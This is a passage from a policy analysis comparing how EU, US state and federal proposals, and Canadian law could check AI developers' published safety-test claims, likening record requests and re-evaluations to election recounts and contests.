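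This ban is harder to apply to weak elicitation. A developer that stopped each attempt too early but published the time limit has misled few careful readers. If it did not publish the limit, its claim is easier to challenge, though the attorney general would still need an expert to explain why the limit mattered. Wording that could be more informative is not necessarily materially misleading either. For example, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

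The European rule is different because the fines mentioned in Article 91 are for misleading answers to the Commission, and a system card is not such an answer. The rule also covers incomplete answers, so the wording of the Commission's request matters a great deal. A developer asked for "the records supporting the published score" can send 200 transcripts and has arguably answered in full. If the Commission instead requests the records of every run of that test on any version of the model, a developer that sends only those 200 has answered incompletely and risks a fine.

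The penalties also differ greatly in size. California's is at most $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million. For a company of that size, the American penalties matter mostly because of the publicity and what a lawsuit would reveal.

### Three proposals in Congress

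No US federal law gives an authority comparable powers, but members of Congress have made three proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
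|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would check models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

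The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on who runs the test. Its evaluators would work inside the company, as METR's team does at Anthropic, but the company could not ask them to leave. They would test models before the company used them internally, a stage at which Europe's research exemption makes it unclear whether its rules apply. An evaluator present while staff run a test could also see discarded runs that nobody logged, which a later request for records would not reveal.

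The other two bills would leave the checking to independent organizations, which could bring more expertise than a new government office could hire quickly. But it would matter a great deal who chooses and pays them.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The draft has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. Meanwhile, the White House's SI (superintelligence) Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The MONITOR Act would in effect write into law the Trump administration's current approach of approving models before release.

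As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three proposals focus on whether a model is safe to release. None creates a separate procedure for checking a score a developer has already published.

### Canada's advertising rule

Canada's elections have both kinds of check, but it appears that no federal body can carry out either one on AI developers' safety tests. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a 2022 bill, would have let a minister demand records and order an independent audit. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and no law with similar powers seems to have replaced it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in November 2024, does research and cannot compel a company to answer. The Privacy Commissioner can demand evidence, but only about how a company handles personal information.

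An older law, the Competition Act, may cover some safety claims anyway. Its section on marketing, 74.01, has two separate grounds that resemble the two checks. Paragraph (a) covers statements that are false or misleading in a material respect, and a court has to consider a statement's general impression as well as its literal meaning. Paragraph (b) covers claims about a product's performance that are not based on an "adequate and proper test". The company has to prove that it did such a test, and it can lose even if the claim is true.

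A developer that advertises safeguards blocking 99% of dangerous requests has made something very like a performance claim. A statement in a system card that a model falls below a danger threshold fits the section less well, because a court would first have to accept that the developer published it to promote a product, and the developer would surely dispute that. Even if the section applied, the Competition Bureau has no special expertise in AI, and although it can get a court order for records, it has no power to run its own test inside the developer's systems.

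### One authority, one clock

None of the AI laws separates the two checks as the Canada Elections Act does. The AI Act comes closest, since the Commission needs little reason to request records but must meet further conditions before it evaluates a model. But these are steps in a single investigation. An error in adding up a score and a badly designed test can both lead to the same proceedings, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the Canadian rule that bars recount complaints from a contest. One advantage is that the Commission can correct an addition error it finds while examining a test, which a Canadian court hearing a contest is not allowed to do.

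The Commission's deadline is also the same for both kinds of fault. A candidate in Canada has days to seek a recount and usually about a month to bring a contest, whereas the Commission has five years to impose a fine for either fault. The five years start again each time it takes a step such as requesting information, normally up to a total of ten. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information. These rules allow for evidence that emerges late, but they give neither side a quick, final ruling on the arithmetic. None of these laws provides for an automatic recomputation when a score lands just below a threshold, whereas Canadian law provides for an automatic recount when a vote is very close.

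The greatest difference is who decides. A Canadian judge has no part in running the election. The European Commission investigates the developer, can test its model, decides whether it broke the rules and sets the fine. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. In California and New York, the attorney general investigates, but a court decides.

Outsiders have little power to start an official check of an AI developer. In Canada, any eligible voter in a district may contest its election, and the court must then rule. In Europe, a company that builds a product on a general-purpose model may file a complaint against the model's provider, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The company must identify itself and give enough information for the Commission to assess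 the alleged breach. It cannot force the Commission to open proceedings, but if its complaint leads to them, the Commission must hear its views before closing them. Such a company may know a lot about how the model behaves, but it depends on the provider it would be accusing. People who work with a provider can report it anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

Under California's SB 53, members of the public can report a serious safety incident, and certain employees who raise concerns can sue if their employer retaliates. But only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, including those for a misleading safety claim. Canada's Competition Act gives the public more power to challenge misleading marketing. Any six adult residents can ask for an inquiry, and since June 2025 a private group can bring its own case to the Competition Tribunal if the Tribunal agrees that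 the case is in the public interest.
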